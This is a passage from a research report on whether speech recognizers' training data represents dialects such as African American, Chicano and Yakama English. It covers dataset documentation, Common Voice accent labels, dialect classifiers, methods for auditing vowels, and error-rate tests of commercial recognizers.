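Agnew and colleagues found much the same when they looked more closely at nine of the largest and most used datasets in their sample. None of them records the speakers' race or ethnicity. Four are speech corpora: Common Voice, LibriVox, GigaSpeech and VCTK, which has about 44 hours of people reading sentences, mostly from a Scottish newspaper. The audit found a record of GigaSpeech's language but not of its speakers' age, gender or accent.

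*Sound Check* lists accent information for VCTK and LibriVox but not for Common Voice. Reid and Williams say Common Voice does have it. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues describe a free-text field in which Common Voice volunteers identify their own accents, so the *Sound Check* entry is probably a mistake. The mistake is small, but it suggests that even a yes-or-no question about a well-known dataset can be hard to answer from the documents.

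With so little information about the speakers, Agnew and colleagues counted words such as "woman", "Muslim" and "gay" in the transcripts to see how often different groups were mentioned. These counts can't show who is speaking or with what accent, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not assess the demographics of the people in the recordings.

### Why the answers are hard to compare

Reid and Williams had to cross-check websites, papers and files inside the datasets to find out whether a document covered an item. They also interviewed 13 practitioners who work with voice or similar data, out of 32 they approached. One complained that there is no common format: "Everybody has their own JSON", a type of file that often holds a dataset's metadata. Another had used a popular dataset for some time before listening to it and noticing that all the voices were North American, although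 the dataset's paper stated this explicitly.

A third interviewee pointed out that nobody can listen to 100,000 hours of audio, so developers who fall back on listening sample at random and hope to catch any problems.

Dataset documents that do mention accents may define them differently. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues examined five popular datasets in detail and found three definitions. Common Voice lets volunteers describe their own accents. VoxPopuli, the European Parliament dataset, uses the speaker's country of origin. LibriSpeech counts speech as accented if a recognizer built for standard English transcribes it badly.

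Each definition of "accented" would classify the speakers in this report differently. Labels based on country of origin would group African American, Chicano and Yakama English with mainstream US English. Labels based on a recognizer's accuracy can't distinguish an unfamiliar vowel from a noisy microphone, and they reflect the recognizer's own weaknesses. Self-description comes closest to dialect, but two people who speak alike may describe their speech differently. Because the definitions differ, adding up the "accented" hours across the three datasets would give a meaningless total.

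Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues propose a standard set of questions as a remedy. They start from the datasheet, an existing questionnaire on how and why the creators of a dataset made it, and add questions specific to speech. Several concern dialect:

- How did the creators decide which linguistic groups to focus on?
- Does the dataset use standard definitions of those groups, and how does it identify them?
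- How is the speech distributed among the groups?
- If people transcribed the recordings, how well did they know the dialects and accents?

On the last question, the paper cites earlier research that found systematic errors in transcripts of African American English.

A dataset whose documentation fully answered these questions would be far easier to judge than most are now. An auditor could at least see how many hours came from each group and whether the group labels referred to dialect, ethnicity or birthplace. But none of the questions covers how speakers pronounce particular vowels, so the auditor would still have to infer accent coverage from the labels.

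Dataset creators don't have to complete a datasheet, and an outsider can't do it for them afterwards. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues tried to for the five popular datasets, but some questions could only be answered by the creators. Detailed records can also harm the speakers, and the researchers advise creators to get consent before releasing personal metadata. In a community as small as the Yakama one, a speaker's age, gender and home town could be enough to identify them.

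### What the makers of recognizers publish

Private datasets usually have even less public documentation. Agnew and colleagues found 77 proprietary datasets used in their sample of papers. The researchers who used them had not released 61 of them, often without giving a reason. Some public data has also become harder to get. Spotify withdrew its podcast dataset in December 2023, and because YouTube limits downloads, the auditors would have needed several months to fetch one collection of its clips.

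Companies probably have some of the missing information. One of Reid and Williams's interviewees, who creates datasets to order, described receiving specifications with a "percentage of different accents or gender or whatever". This suggests that at least some buyers track accents, though the data delivered may not match the specifications. Reid and Williams did not examine private datasets, but they think the documentation for them is unlikely to be very different, and they cite two interview studies in support.

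**OpenAI** has disclosed less as its recognizers have improved. Its 2022 paper on Whisper gave the hours of training audio in total and by language, but not by dialect. *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (2025) credits the accuracy of gpt-4o-transcribe partly to "diverse, high-quality audio datasets". In it, OpenAI promises better results on accents but gives no hours, sources or breakdown of the speakers.

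OpenAI launched three more audio models in May 2026 with *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). A summary of the release, *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, lists their training data as undisclosed. In July OpenAI released two more recognizers and again claimed more accurate transcripts across accents, according to *OpenAI引入两种转录模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The error rates in that article are averages over 22 languages and over nine languages, so they don't measure how well the models handle different accents of English.

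Microsoft, whose earlier model cards do not describe the speakers in the training data, introduced a newer recognizer on December 3, 2026. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5*, the recognizer supports 65 languages. Vendors advertise such numbers, but a system can add dozens of languages without adding any African American English to its training data.

Google reported training BigSSL, a research speech model, on a million hours of YouTube audio, a figure cited by Agnew and colleagues. Markl and McNulty (2022), in *Language technology practitioners as language managers*, cite an earlier Google system trained on "representative voice search data". They point out that such data represents a company's users, who may differ from the general population. Even a perfectly representative sample would contain little speech from a small group.

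Markl and McNulty used privacy notices and academic papers to work out what training data Amazon, Apple and Meta used. They concluded that commercial recognizers were trained at least partly on customers' voice commands and dictation, which employees transcribed. Meta, then called Facebook, had also trained a recognizer on publicly shared user videos in 51 languages. Amazon, Google and Microsoft published no detailed documentation of the recognizers they sold. This was the situation in 2022, and the companies may have changed their data sources since.

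**NVIDIA** discloses more about Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2, an open English recognizer. Its 2025 model card lists about 120,000 hours of training data. People transcribed about 10,000 of those hours, and software labeled the rest. The card also names the datasets, including LibriSpeech, Common Voice and VCTK. It has no accent breakdown, but outsiders can look up the named datasets and examine them, which isn't possible for gpt-4o-transcribe.

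### Choosing speech without a stated policy

Markl and McNulty argue that developers act as language managers when they choose training speech. In sociolinguistics, language management means trying to influence which kinds of language people use and value. A government does this openly when it picks an official language. A speech company rarely has a written policy on dialects, but its choice of training data still determines whose speech its product handles well. On this view, the company is setting language policy even when it leaves out a dialect by oversight.

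Markl and McNulty cite an example from a 2019 book by the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. In 2015 an employee working on Siri, Apple's voice assistant, asked why African American English was not a priority when Singaporean English was. The supervisor replied, "Well, Apple products are for the premium market." Markl and McNulty treat this as Apple's de facto policy, which puts a lot of weight on one supervisor's remark, as an employee remembered it. The remark does suggest how a gap in coverage could arise from a commercial judgment, without anyone deciding to exclude a group, but it doesn't show what was in Siri's training data, then or now.

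HireVue sells software that screens job applicants, partly by analyzing their recorded speech. According to an independent audit, its training data was balanced by race, gender, region and type of job. But Markl and McNulty note that nobody had studied bias by accent, among either native or second-language speakers.

A dataset can look balanced by race and still have poor coverage of a dialect. Suppose a fifth of the speakers are African American, and all of them use mainstream vowels in job interviews. The dataset would contain almost none of the raised vowels that many speakers use at home. HireVue also let client companies customize the training data, so an audit of the standard version might not apply to the version used for a given applicant.

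### Whether the law requires more

Two recent laws require developers to publish information about training data. Neither clearly covers speech recognizers, and neither requires a breakdown by accent.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video.

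The duty does not cover a model that only transcribes speech. A large recognizer could meet both conditions, since it outputs text, but the guidelines give speech transcription as an example of a task too narrow to count, however much computing power was used in training.

Recognizers built from general models are a harder case. OpenAI says gpt-4o-transcribe builds on GPT-4o, which can do far more than transcribe. A summary for the general model might have to cover the audio in its training data, but it's less clear whether it would have to cover recordings that the developer added only for the transcription version. Even for the data it covers, the Commission's template requires only the kinds of data, their main sources and their size in broad ranges, so a provider could complete it without revealing how many hours of any dialect the training data contained.

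California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover twelve points, none of which is accent or dialect. The points include the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, and whether the datasets contain personal information.

It is debatable whether the California law covers speech recognizers. It defines generative AI as AI that can produce synthetic content, such as text, that emulates the structure and characteristics of its training data. A recognizer with a decoder generates text piece by piece, in the style of the transcripts it learned from. But a transcript is supposed to record what someone said, and it would be odd to call an accurate one synthetic. A developer could reasonably argue that the law doesn't require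 it to publish a summary.

### What missing documentation proves

When a company publishes no breakdown by accent or dialect, readers can't tell whether coverage is good or poor. For example, a hypothetical developer might disclose only that its training set contains 500,000 hours of English. That set would include 50 hours of African American English if the dialect made up 0.01% of the total, and 25,000 hours if it made up 5%. The published total is consistent with both, although the two recognizers would probably perform very differently on that dialect.

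A company's silence about the accents in its training data seems to be weak evidence of poor coverage. It is some evidence, since vendors do advertise their accuracy on accents, and a company with good coverage would probably want to mention it. But OpenAI also doesn't disclose total hours or sources, and competition and copyright seem likelier motives for that than hiding a shortage of dialect speech. The company may also not know which accents its data contains. Markl and McNulty doubt that a company could, or should, reliably infer customers' accent or race from their recordings.

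A well-documented dataset can still have poor accent coverage. VCTK labels its speakers' accents but has only about 44 hours of speech. GigaSpeech's documents give almost no information about its speakers, yet if just 0.5% of its 10,000 hours were African American English, it would have 50 hours of that dialect, more than all the speech in VCTK.

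## What audits of accent labels and recordings found in public datasets

Some public corpora include labels for speakers' accent, home region or race. Anyone who downloads them can count the labels and listen to the recordings, so an audit can go beyond the documentation. The findings still depend on which labels the creators offered, how many speakers have one, and whether the labels indicate how speakers pronounce vowels.

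### Six widely used corpora

Much of the research on English speech recognition relies on the same few corpora. TIMIT, one of the oldest, has 630 Americans reading ten sentences each. *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023), which introduces a newer and more varied collection, describes both TIMIT and the audiobook corpus LibriSpeech as American English read speech. The table covers these two and four others. Its Switchboard entry describes Switchboard-2, the second collection in that family of telephone corpora.

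| Corpus | Speech | Speakers | Closest thing to a dialect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | Read sentences | Americans from several regions | Race and home region |
| Switchboard-2 | Phone calls between strangers | Mostly students at US universities | City and state where the speaker grew up |
| LibriSpeech | Audiobooks | Volunteer readers | None |
| TED-LIUM | TED talks | Invited speakers | None |
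| Common Voice | Read sentences | Volunteers worldwide | Accent, chosen from a list or self-described |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament speeches | Mostly European politicians | Country of origin |

None of the six datasets has a standard label for African American, Chicano or Indigenous English. TIMIT comes closest because it records race, but an African American speaker in TIMIT may have read the sentences with mainstream vowels. Common Voice volunteers can type in a description such as "African American English", though nothing prompts them to. VoxPopuli probably contains almost no speech in any of these varieties.

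CORAAL, the corpus of African American speech, doesn't need an accent label because its creators set out to record African American communities. According to *Common Voice and Accent Choice* (Reid and Williams, 2023), it also gives each speaker's city, education and occupation. Reid and Williams compared the accent information in a dozen open datasets and found that none used a standard format. They also contacted ten commercial data providers, and three replied. These companies usually label accents by country or region, as the client specifies.

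In *Mind the data gap(s)*, Markl (2022) examined Switchboard-2 and Common Voice using a list of questions: whose voices are missing, who planned, owns and labeled the dataset, whom the gaps could harm, why the gaps exist and what the creators could have done differently. Markl answered these questions mostly from the datasets' documentation and chose the two examples to illustrate the method, not to prove that the datasets are unbalanced.

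The Linguistic Data Consortium recorded Switchboard-2 in the late 1990s in two phases, with 657 and 679 speakers recruited mainly through universities and personal networks. Their average age was about 24, and most had grown up in the United States, largely on the East Coast and in the Midwest. The US Department of Defense paid for the collection for research on identifying speakers by voice. Developers later used parts of it to test speech recognizers.

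The documentation doesn't record race or ethnicity. Markl cites a separate study that found few features of written African American English in the transcripts. This is better evidence than a missing label because it comes from the speakers' own words, but it covers only grammar and vocabulary. Someone can use standard grammar and still pronounce "pen" like "pin". The speakers were also talking to strangers, which may have made them more formal.

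A speaker's city and state help identify regional patterns such as the Northern Cities Shift, but they are much less useful for African American English, since neighbors in Chicago or St. Louis can have very different vowels.

### Who labels their accent in Common Voice

Common Voice has more accent labels than any other corpus, and researchers have audited it the most. Mozilla, its creator, wants it to represent diverse voices. Markl found that 51% of the recordings in release 7.0, from 2021, had no accent label. Most of the labeled speech was from the United States or England. The documentation listed 45% as male and 15% as female, and did not account for the other 40%.

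Markl suggests several reasons for these gaps. The website did not require volunteers to describe themselves, or strongly encourage them to. People with more money and free time find it easier to take part. Some speakers of stigmatized varieties may think their English isn't the kind Mozilla wants, and others may not want their voices in the dataset. These explanations are plausible, but documentation can't show how much each one matters.

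The most recent English release with published counts, from March 2026, contains 3,766 hours in about 2.57 million clips from 99,724 speakers (Mozilla Common Voice, *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0*, 2026). The table shows some of its 17 accent labels. The last two rows are sums and differences calculated from the published counts.

| Accent label | Clips | Share of clips | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
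| United States English | 572,552 | 22.2% | 10,918 |
| England English | 203,338 | 7.9% | 3,419 |
| India and South Asia | 152,535 | 5.9% | 3,011 |
| Canadian English | 98,459 | 3.8% | 1,214 |
| Scottish English | 68,091 | 2.6% | 267 |
| Other | 199,478 | 7.7% | 1,651 |
| All 17 labels | 1,483,773 | 57.6% | 23,208 |
| No label | 1,090,631 | 42.4% | 76,516 |

If some clips count under two labels, more than 42% of clips have no accent label. Even so, the share of clips with a label seems to have grown since release 7.0. Labels are much scarcer among speakers, more than three quarters of whom have none.

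The "United States English" row comes to about 840 hours at the average clip length of 5.3 seconds, but the label doesn't show how much of that speech, if any, is African American, Chicano or Indigenous English.

Many hours of audio can also come from few speakers. The Scottish clips total about 100 hours but come from only 267 people, an average of 255 clips each. Canada has 45% more clips but more than four times as many speakers. A recognizer trained on the Scottish clips could learn the habits of a few dozen prolific contributors and still do poorly on other Scottish speakers.

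Release 26.0 has since come out. Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* reports 598 more hours across all languages, so the English totals can't have changed much.

Nearly all of this speech is formal. About 93% of the sentences come from Wikipedia, and a sample from the release includes "Pus collects in the renal pelvis and causes distension of the kidney." Mozilla also collects spontaneous speech, but *Common Voice Spontaneous Speech 3.0* (2026) has only 18 hours in English, from 596 people.

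Other volunteers decide whether each recording matches its sentence. As of release 25.0, they had rejected 310,527 English clips, about 14% of those with a verdict. Markl notes that Mozilla asks these reviewers to keep accent variation in mind but does not take their own backgrounds into account. A reviewer who hears "pin" where the sentence has "pen" might reject a good recording. The release doesn't break down rejections by accent, so it's hard to say how often this happens.

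### How volunteers describe their own accents

In mid-2022 Mozilla began letting Common Voice volunteers describe their accents in their own words as well as choose from the list. It told them that an accent is "the way you pronounce words" and invited them to share anything they felt was relevant. Reid and Williams used the first results to study how people describe accents when they aren't limited to a list.

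They started with about 1.6 million validated recordings in release 11, reduced these to one row per speaker and dropped everyone who had given no accent, which left 14,822 entries. They then merged descriptions that meant the same thing (about ten ways of writing "Midwestern United States") and split descriptions that contained several pieces of information. For example, "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent" became three items: a place, the name of a prestige British accent and a marker of strength.

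There were 164 distinct accents, 16 from Mozilla's list and 148 from the speakers. Of these, 112 were geographic: 42 countries, 44 regions within countries, 15 larger regions, 10 cities and one other place. Only five described a feature of pronunciation, such as pronounced r's, and a few speakers called their accents "sultry" or "sassy".

Reid and Williams conclude that existing datasets represent accents geographically and mostly by nation. Reid reports that the published version of the paper, which used release 13 and added a comparison with Kiswahili, found the same pattern in speakers' own descriptions, along with more varied descriptions. In release 11, though, slightly more of the distinct labels named regions within countries than named countries. The national pattern is stronger by number of speakers, since most picked a country from the list.

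Very few people had used the new text field by then. Seventeen speakers mentioned the Midwest, six mentioned the American South, and seven wrote "Latino". "Latino" is probably the closest of these to Chicano English, but it could equally describe someone who grew up speaking Spanish in Peru. With so few entries, the absence of a dialect from the descriptions is poor evidence that the dataset has no speakers of it.

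Reid and Williams point out that Mozilla validates the words in a recording but not the accent label, and that the list probably influences what people type. The Edinburgh researchers had a trained linguist standardize their speakers' descriptions, but they still warn in *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* that the labels are not definitive. Many of their speakers had lived in several places and may not have one "true" accent.

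### What missing labels leave open

Suppose that a corpus has 1,000 hours of English, that 450 of those hours have an accent label, and that speakers have marked 1% of the labeled hours, or 4.5 hours, as African American English. The share in the whole corpus could be higher or lower than 1%, because the other 550 hours could contain any mix of accents.

Based on the labels alone, African American English could make up anywhere from 0.45% to 55.45% of the corpus. The total is 4.5 hours if none of the unlabeled speech is African American English, and 4.5 + 550 = 554.5 hours if all of it is.

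The 1% estimate follows only if African American English speakers label their speech as often as everyone else. Statisticians call this missing at random. More generally, if speakers have labeled a share q of the African American English in the corpus, then

total hours of African American English = 4.5 / q

| Share of African American English that has a label (q) | Total hours | Share of corpus |
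|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 45%, the same as for the whole corpus | 10 | 1% |
| 22.5% | 20 | 2% |
| 9% | 50 | 5% |

Speakers of a given dialect may be more or less likely than average to label their accent, so q may not equal the average. Someone who has always been told their English is wrong might leave the field blank, while someone proud of their dialect might make a point of naming it. In Common Voice 25.0, speakers with a label contributed about 64 clips each, compared with 14 for those without one. Some of this difference could come from counting the same person several times, but it suggests that people who fill in the form are not a random sample of volunteers.

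An auditor could narrow the range by listening to some of the unlabeled speech. Assume for simplicity that everyone recorded the same amount. If linguists who know the dialect listen to 400 randomly chosen unlabeled speakers and identify 8 as speaking African American English, that is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 4%. The share in the whole corpus is then between

0.45% + 0.55 × 1% ≈ 1.0% and 0.45% + 0.55 × 4% ≈ 2.7%

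This is far better than a range of 0.45% to 55.45%, and it would take a few people perhaps a week. But the listeners would have to recognize the dialect from people reading formal sentences. If they miss half of its speakers, the estimate for the unlabeled speech will be half what it should be.

The example also assumes that the labels people did give are correct and specific enough. In Common Voice they usually aren't specific enough, because African American English may be under "United States English", under "Other" or among the unlabeled clips, which together make up about 72% of release 25.0. The published table therefore shows only that the share of African American English is between zero and about 72%. The upper figure is implausible, but the labels don't rule it out.

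### Poor recordings and mislabeled varieties

Labels can also be wrong. In *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, the Google researchers Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025) audited three multilingual datasets, Common Voice 17.0, VoxPopuli and FLEURS. FLEURS contains recordings of native speakers reading translated Wikipedia sentences. The researchers ran automatic checks on background noise, the proportion of speech and clip length, and asked native speakers of about 40 languages to review 100 random samples from each language's part of a dataset.

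They sort the problems into two kinds. The first, which they call micro-level, are faults in recording or management that can occur in any language and that software can often detect. In Common Voice, 35 languages had a median clip length under four seconds. The Taiwanese Southern Min section contained 21 hours of audio, but only 48.3% of it, about 10 hours, was usable speech. Some languages had a single speaker.

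These faults make published hours an unreliable measure of coverage. The researchers recommend measuring the amount of speech in a dataset in transcribed words instead of hours. An audit of English dialects could count words too, since 10 hours of hesitant voice commands may contain far fewer vowels than 10 hours of lively conversation.

The other kind, macro-level problems, comes from misunderstanding how a community uses its language. Automatic checks on sound quality don't reveal them. For example, the researchers' software classified about 90% of the 3,120 sentences in the Cantonese section of FLEURS as standard written Chinese, which is based on Mandarin, and none as Cantonese; it couldn't classify the rest. Similarly, 98.6% of the sentences in the section labeled Egyptian Arabic were in the formal standard that Arabic speakers share across countries.

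Lau and colleagues measured how test results change when the training and test data use different written standards of Norwegian, which has two. A recognizer trained on one of them, Bokmål, had a word error rate of 23.8% on FLEURS, whose Norwegian is mostly Bokmål, and 49.1% on Common Voice, whose Norwegian is mostly in the other standard. Most of the additional errors were spelling variants, so the recognizer may have recognized the words reasonably well. The two test sets also differ in other ways, so the gap shouldn't be attributed to spelling alone.

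The audit's main results don't cover dialects of English. The researchers found macro-level problems mostly in languages without strong institutions, such as schools and dictionaries that teach a standard. English has many such institutions, but a dialect of English can lack them. The researchers observe that the usual system of language codes has no code for African American English. A dataset organized by these codes therefore labels it "English".

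They also found that neither Common Voice nor FLEURS specifies which dialects each language section is meant to cover. The Fula section of FLEURS, for instance, contains only the dialect spoken across Senegal, although the Guinean variety has more speakers. A developer who saw only the language name might assume that the data covered both. A developer could make the same mistake with "United States English", for which auditors have no list of intended dialects to check the recordings against.

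A shortage of Chicano English, for example, can have two very different causes. Volunteers may have contributed plenty of it on bad microphones, in which case better recordings would help. Or the dataset's creators may never have considered it a separate variety, so they would have had no reason to look for it. An automatic quality check is likely to catch only the first problem.

### Labeling dialects with software

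Listening to a whole corpus is impractical, so some researchers train classifiers to guess the speaker's dialect. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe one of the largest such projects in *Voxlect*. They combined 30 public corpora in eleven language groups, with more than 2 million training clips, 247,098 of them in English. One use they propose is adding dialect labels to existing speech datasets so that developers can compare a recognizer's errors across dialects.

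Voxlect builds on a large existing speech model, such as Whisper, which turns a clip into many layers of numbers. A classifier takes a weighted average of these layers, processes it further, averages the result over the length of the clip and outputs a probability for each dialect. Developers train the classifier and a small set of weights added to the speech model so that the probabilities match the labels in the training data.

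The first difficulty is that accent labels can omit dialects that recognizers handle badly. Feng and colleagues open their paper by naming African American Vernacular English and Chicano English as two such dialects, but their English categories include only one for all of North America, compared with five for the British Isles. The others cover regions, such as Oceania and South Asia, or groups of first languages, such as Slavic and Romance. There is no category for African American, Chicano or Indigenous English.

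This was a reasonable choice because the corpora used different labels, and the researchers had to find categories that fit all of them. But Voxlect can't measure the coverage of any of these dialects, since even a perfect classifier would put all three under North America. Classification errors might also put some Chicano speakers under Romance, the category for people whose first language is a Romance language such as Spanish, because of similarities in sound.

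Newer classifiers draw on much the same recordings. *AccentCL* (October 2026) uses a Whisper model to process audio from ten English corpora, including Common Voice and VoxPopuli. *Beyond Controllability* (November 2026) trains a classifier mainly on Common Voice 17 to identify accents from six regions. The classifier, built to judge the accents of synthetic voices, scored between 0.825 and 0.918 on every region, where 1 is perfect and both missed and false identifications lower the score.

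Those scores are good, and the test was careful in some respects because no speaker appeared in both the training and test data, and no one contributed more than 150 clips. But the test speech came from the same corpora as the training speech, with the same kind of labels, so the test shows that the classifier can reproduce those labels for new volunteers, not how it would classify people who never volunteered. *AccentCL* includes a harder test on two collections that none of the compared systems had trained on.

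Errors in software that identifies which language someone is speaking suggest how accents might affect speech recognizers. Bafna and Wiesner (2025), in *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, found that a widely used model correctly identified mainstream English accents in Common Voice as English 87.6% of the time, but averaged below 60% for second-language accents. When it misidentified Dutch-accented English, it usually chose Dutch. The model seems to rely more on short stretches of sound, which are similar in Dutch and Dutch-accented English, than on the words.

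These were second-language accents, so the numbers are little evidence about native dialects, though the same mechanism could affect those too. A dialect classifier trained on few Yakama speakers has to place them by their resemblance to groups that are better represented in its training data. It will do worst on the speech that is rarest in that data, which is likely to be the speech an audit most needs to find.

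Even a classifier with the right category can give a badly wrong count when a dialect is rare. Suppose that 1% of a 1,000-hour corpus is African American English, and that the classifier correctly flags 90% of it but also flags 5% of everything else. It will flag

0.90 × 10 + 0.05 × 990 = 58.5 hours

Only 9 of these hours are African American English. An auditor who accepted the output without checking it would report a share of almost 6%.

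The auditor can correct for this if the error rates are known:

estimated share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1%, the true share. But the error rates come from test recordings, and the correction fails if they don't hold for the corpus. If the classifier learned the dialect from speakers in one city and detects only 50% of it in the corpus, it flags 54.5 hours, and the corrected estimate is about 0.5%, half the true share. If detection stays at 90% but the false alarm rate is 6% instead of 5%, the estimate is about 2.2%, more than double the true share.

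A classifier can therefore have the same gap in coverage that it is supposed to measure. Closing the gap would take recordings from speakers whose dialect is known independently, preferably from several cities and in the same speaking style as the corpus under audit. More Common Voice recordings wouldn't help much. *AccentCL* adds new accents to an existing classifier while keeping only 2,000 clips from each old accent, about 10% of the original training data, so that the classifier still recognizes the old accents. Someone could try adding African American English from CORAAL this way, though the classifier might learn to recognize interviews rather than the dialect.

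### What an audit of vowels would require

Neither labels nor classifiers measure pronunciation directly. Markl worked from documentation, Reid and Williams from labels, and Lau and colleagues from text, automatic sound checks and listeners' judgments. None of them measured formants, so their audits don't show how often speakers in these corpora pronounce "bat" with a raised vowel. Phoneticians have long had the tools to measure this, at least in public recordings.

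The auditor first has to find each vowel in the recording. A program called a forced aligner uses the audio, the transcript and a pronunciation dictionary to estimate when each sound begins and ends. TIMIT already has hand-marked boundaries. The auditor should classify each vowel by the word it appears in, not by how it sounds. The vowel in "pen" should count as a "pen" vowel even if the speaker says "pin", because the aim is to discover how people pronounce that set of words. An aligner trained on mainstream speech may place some boundaries badly, so someone should check a sample for every group of speakers.

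Next, software measures F1 and F2. One measurement in the middle of the vowel is enough for "bat", but a vowel that glides, as in "time" or "away", needs at least two. The software sometimes mistakes one resonance for another, especially in noisy recordings, so recordings from volunteers' laptop microphones will contain more of these errors than studio recordings.

The measurements then need adjusting for anatomy. One common method expresses each formant relative to the speaker's own vowels:

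adjusted F1 = (F1 − speaker's mean F1) / standard deviation of speaker's F1

For example, suppose one speaker has a mean F1 of 500 hertz, a standard deviation of 100 and a "bat" vowel at 640. Another has a mean of 600, a standard deviation of 120 and a "bat" vowel at 768. Both vowels are 1.4 standard deviations above the speaker's mean, so they are in the same relative position despite the 128-hertz difference. The method works only if the auditor has a reasonable range of vowels from each person.

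After that, the auditor counts vowels by context, because many dialect features appear only next to certain sounds:

| Feature | Vowels to count | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| "Pin" and "pen" merged | Both vowels before n and m | Overlap of the two vowels for each speaker |
| Raised "bat" | "Bat" vowel, separately before n and m | Adjusted F1 |
| "Time" as "tahm" | "Time" vowel before voiced consonants | Change in F1 and F2 during the vowel |
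| "Boot" not fronted | "Boot" vowel, separately before l | Adjusted F2 |
| Yakama "away" | Last vowel of words such as "away" | Change in F1 and F2 during the vowel |

A corpus with thousands of hours of speech can still have too little from each person to identify some accent features. In Common Voice 25.0, speakers without an accent label recorded an average of 14 clips each, or about 75 seconds. If each clip has ten words and one word in a hundred has the "pen" vowel before n or m, an auditor would get one or two examples per speaker, too few to tell whether that person merges "pin" and "pen". The average speaker labeled "United States English" would provide about five.

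Pooling all the speakers in that row would give around 57,000 examples, but it could make distinct vowels look merged. If half of the speakers have a high "pen" and the other half a low "pin", the pooled vowels will overlap even though each person keeps them apart. An auditor therefore has to assess mergers speaker by speaker, and would probably have to concentrate on the minority of volunteers who recorded a lot, who may not be typical.

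Shifts such as a raised vowel in "bat" are easier to audit because each example is informative on its own. The auditor could measure the vowel in recordings from speakers whose variety is known, such as those in CORAAL, and count how many examples of "bat" in the training corpus fall in the same range. This wouldn't require a dialect label for every speaker, and it would correctly include people from elsewhere who share the vowel.

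The audit would also have to count competing vowels. If a corpus has 5,000 examples of "bat" and 50,000 of "bet" with an F1 near 640 hertz, a recognizer without other clues will learn to write "bet". That ratio could be more informative than the number of hours of African American English.

To report counts by variety, the auditor would still need reliable labels for at least a sample of speakers. The counts alone wouldn't establish whether coverage was good enough, because the number of examples of a vowel it takes to train a recognizer depends on the model, how varied the speakers are and how often the surrounding words make clear which word was spoken.

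## What tests of finished recognizers show, and what they imply about training data

In an output test, researchers play speech with a known transcript to a finished recognizer and compare the word error rate (WER) across groups of speakers. They need only the recognizer's transcripts, so they can test commercial products.

### How an output test works

Researchers start with recordings of each group speaking in a similar style. They match the groups on age, gender and other things that affect errors. They treat human transcripts as the correct answers.

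Next, the researchers standardize the text so that spelling habits don't count as errors. If a transcriber writes "he gonna aks her" and the recognizer outputs "he going to ask her", the output has two substitutions and one insertion against a four-word transcript, for a WER of 75%. Changing "gonna" to "going to" and "aks" to "ask" in both texts lowers the WER to zero. If the output had been "he's going to ask her", one error would remain, because adding a verb that the speaker left out changes the speaker's grammar, not just the spelling.

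### Five commercial recognizers in 2020

Much of the later research responds to *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which tested the output of speech recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The companies have since replaced or updated these systems, so the paper's error rates describe earlier systems, not current ones.

The recordings of Black speakers came from CORAAL, the Corpus of Regional African American Language, a growing collection of interviews with African Americans about their lives and communities. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) puts the 2023 release at about 159.5 hours from 222 main speakers. The oldest interviews are from Detroit in 1966 and Washington, DC, in 1968 and 1969. The rest were recorded between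 2003 and 2019 in Washington, New York's Lower East Side, Rochester (New York), Princeville (North Carolina), and Atlanta and Valdosta (Georgia). CORAAL's transcribers keep the speakers' grammar but mostly use standard spelling regardless of pronunciation.

For Black speakers, Koenecke and colleagues used the interviews from Princeville, Rochester and modern Washington. For white speakers, they used interviews from Sacramento and rural Humboldt County in Voices of California, a similar collection. They took uninterrupted stretches of adult speech from both collections, each 5 to 50 seconds long and with generally good sound quality. This gave them 4,445 snippets from 73 Black speakers and 4,372 from 51 white speakers.

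The study used propensity-score matching to make the groups comparable. A statistical model estimated how likely each snippet was to come from a Black speaker, given only the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. Software then paired snippets from Black speakers with snippets from white speakers that had nearly equal estimates. The matched sample had 2,141 snippets per group, from 73 Black and 42 white speakers, and totaled 19.8 hours of audio.

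Averaged over the five products, the word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's product was the most accurate, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's the least, at 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest error rate, 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women. If transcripts with a WER above 50% are considered useless, 23% of the Black speakers' snippets had useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

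The published standard errors, 0.4 and 0.3 percentage points, appear to treat every snippet as independent. That is too optimistic, because each Black speaker contributed about 29 snippets on average and each white speaker about 51. A more cautious calculation treats each speaker as one observation. If individual speakers' error rates had a standard deviation of 12 points, an assumed figure, the standard error of the gap would be

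√(12²/73 + 12²/42) ≈ 2.3 points

The gap of 16 points is about seven times as large, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The results varied a lot by place:

| Site | Speakers | Recording | Median WER | Average dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 | 2004, cassette tape | 38% | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 | 2016, digital | 31% | 0.088 |
| Rochester | 13 | 2016, digital | 20% | 0.047 |
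| Sacramento | 17 | 2014, digital | 18% | Not measured |
| Humboldt County | 25 | 2017, digital | 15% | Not measured |

To measure dialect density, a linguist listened to 50 snippets from each of the three African American sites and counted dialect features of pronunciation and grammar. One 13-word sentence from Princeville had five, including a dropped final consonant in "at" and the phrase "it done changed", for a density of 5/13, or 0.38. Two other linguists each scored ten of the snippets, and their scores correlated with the first linguist's at 0.92 and 0.74. The recognizers tended to make more errors on snippets with more dialect features.

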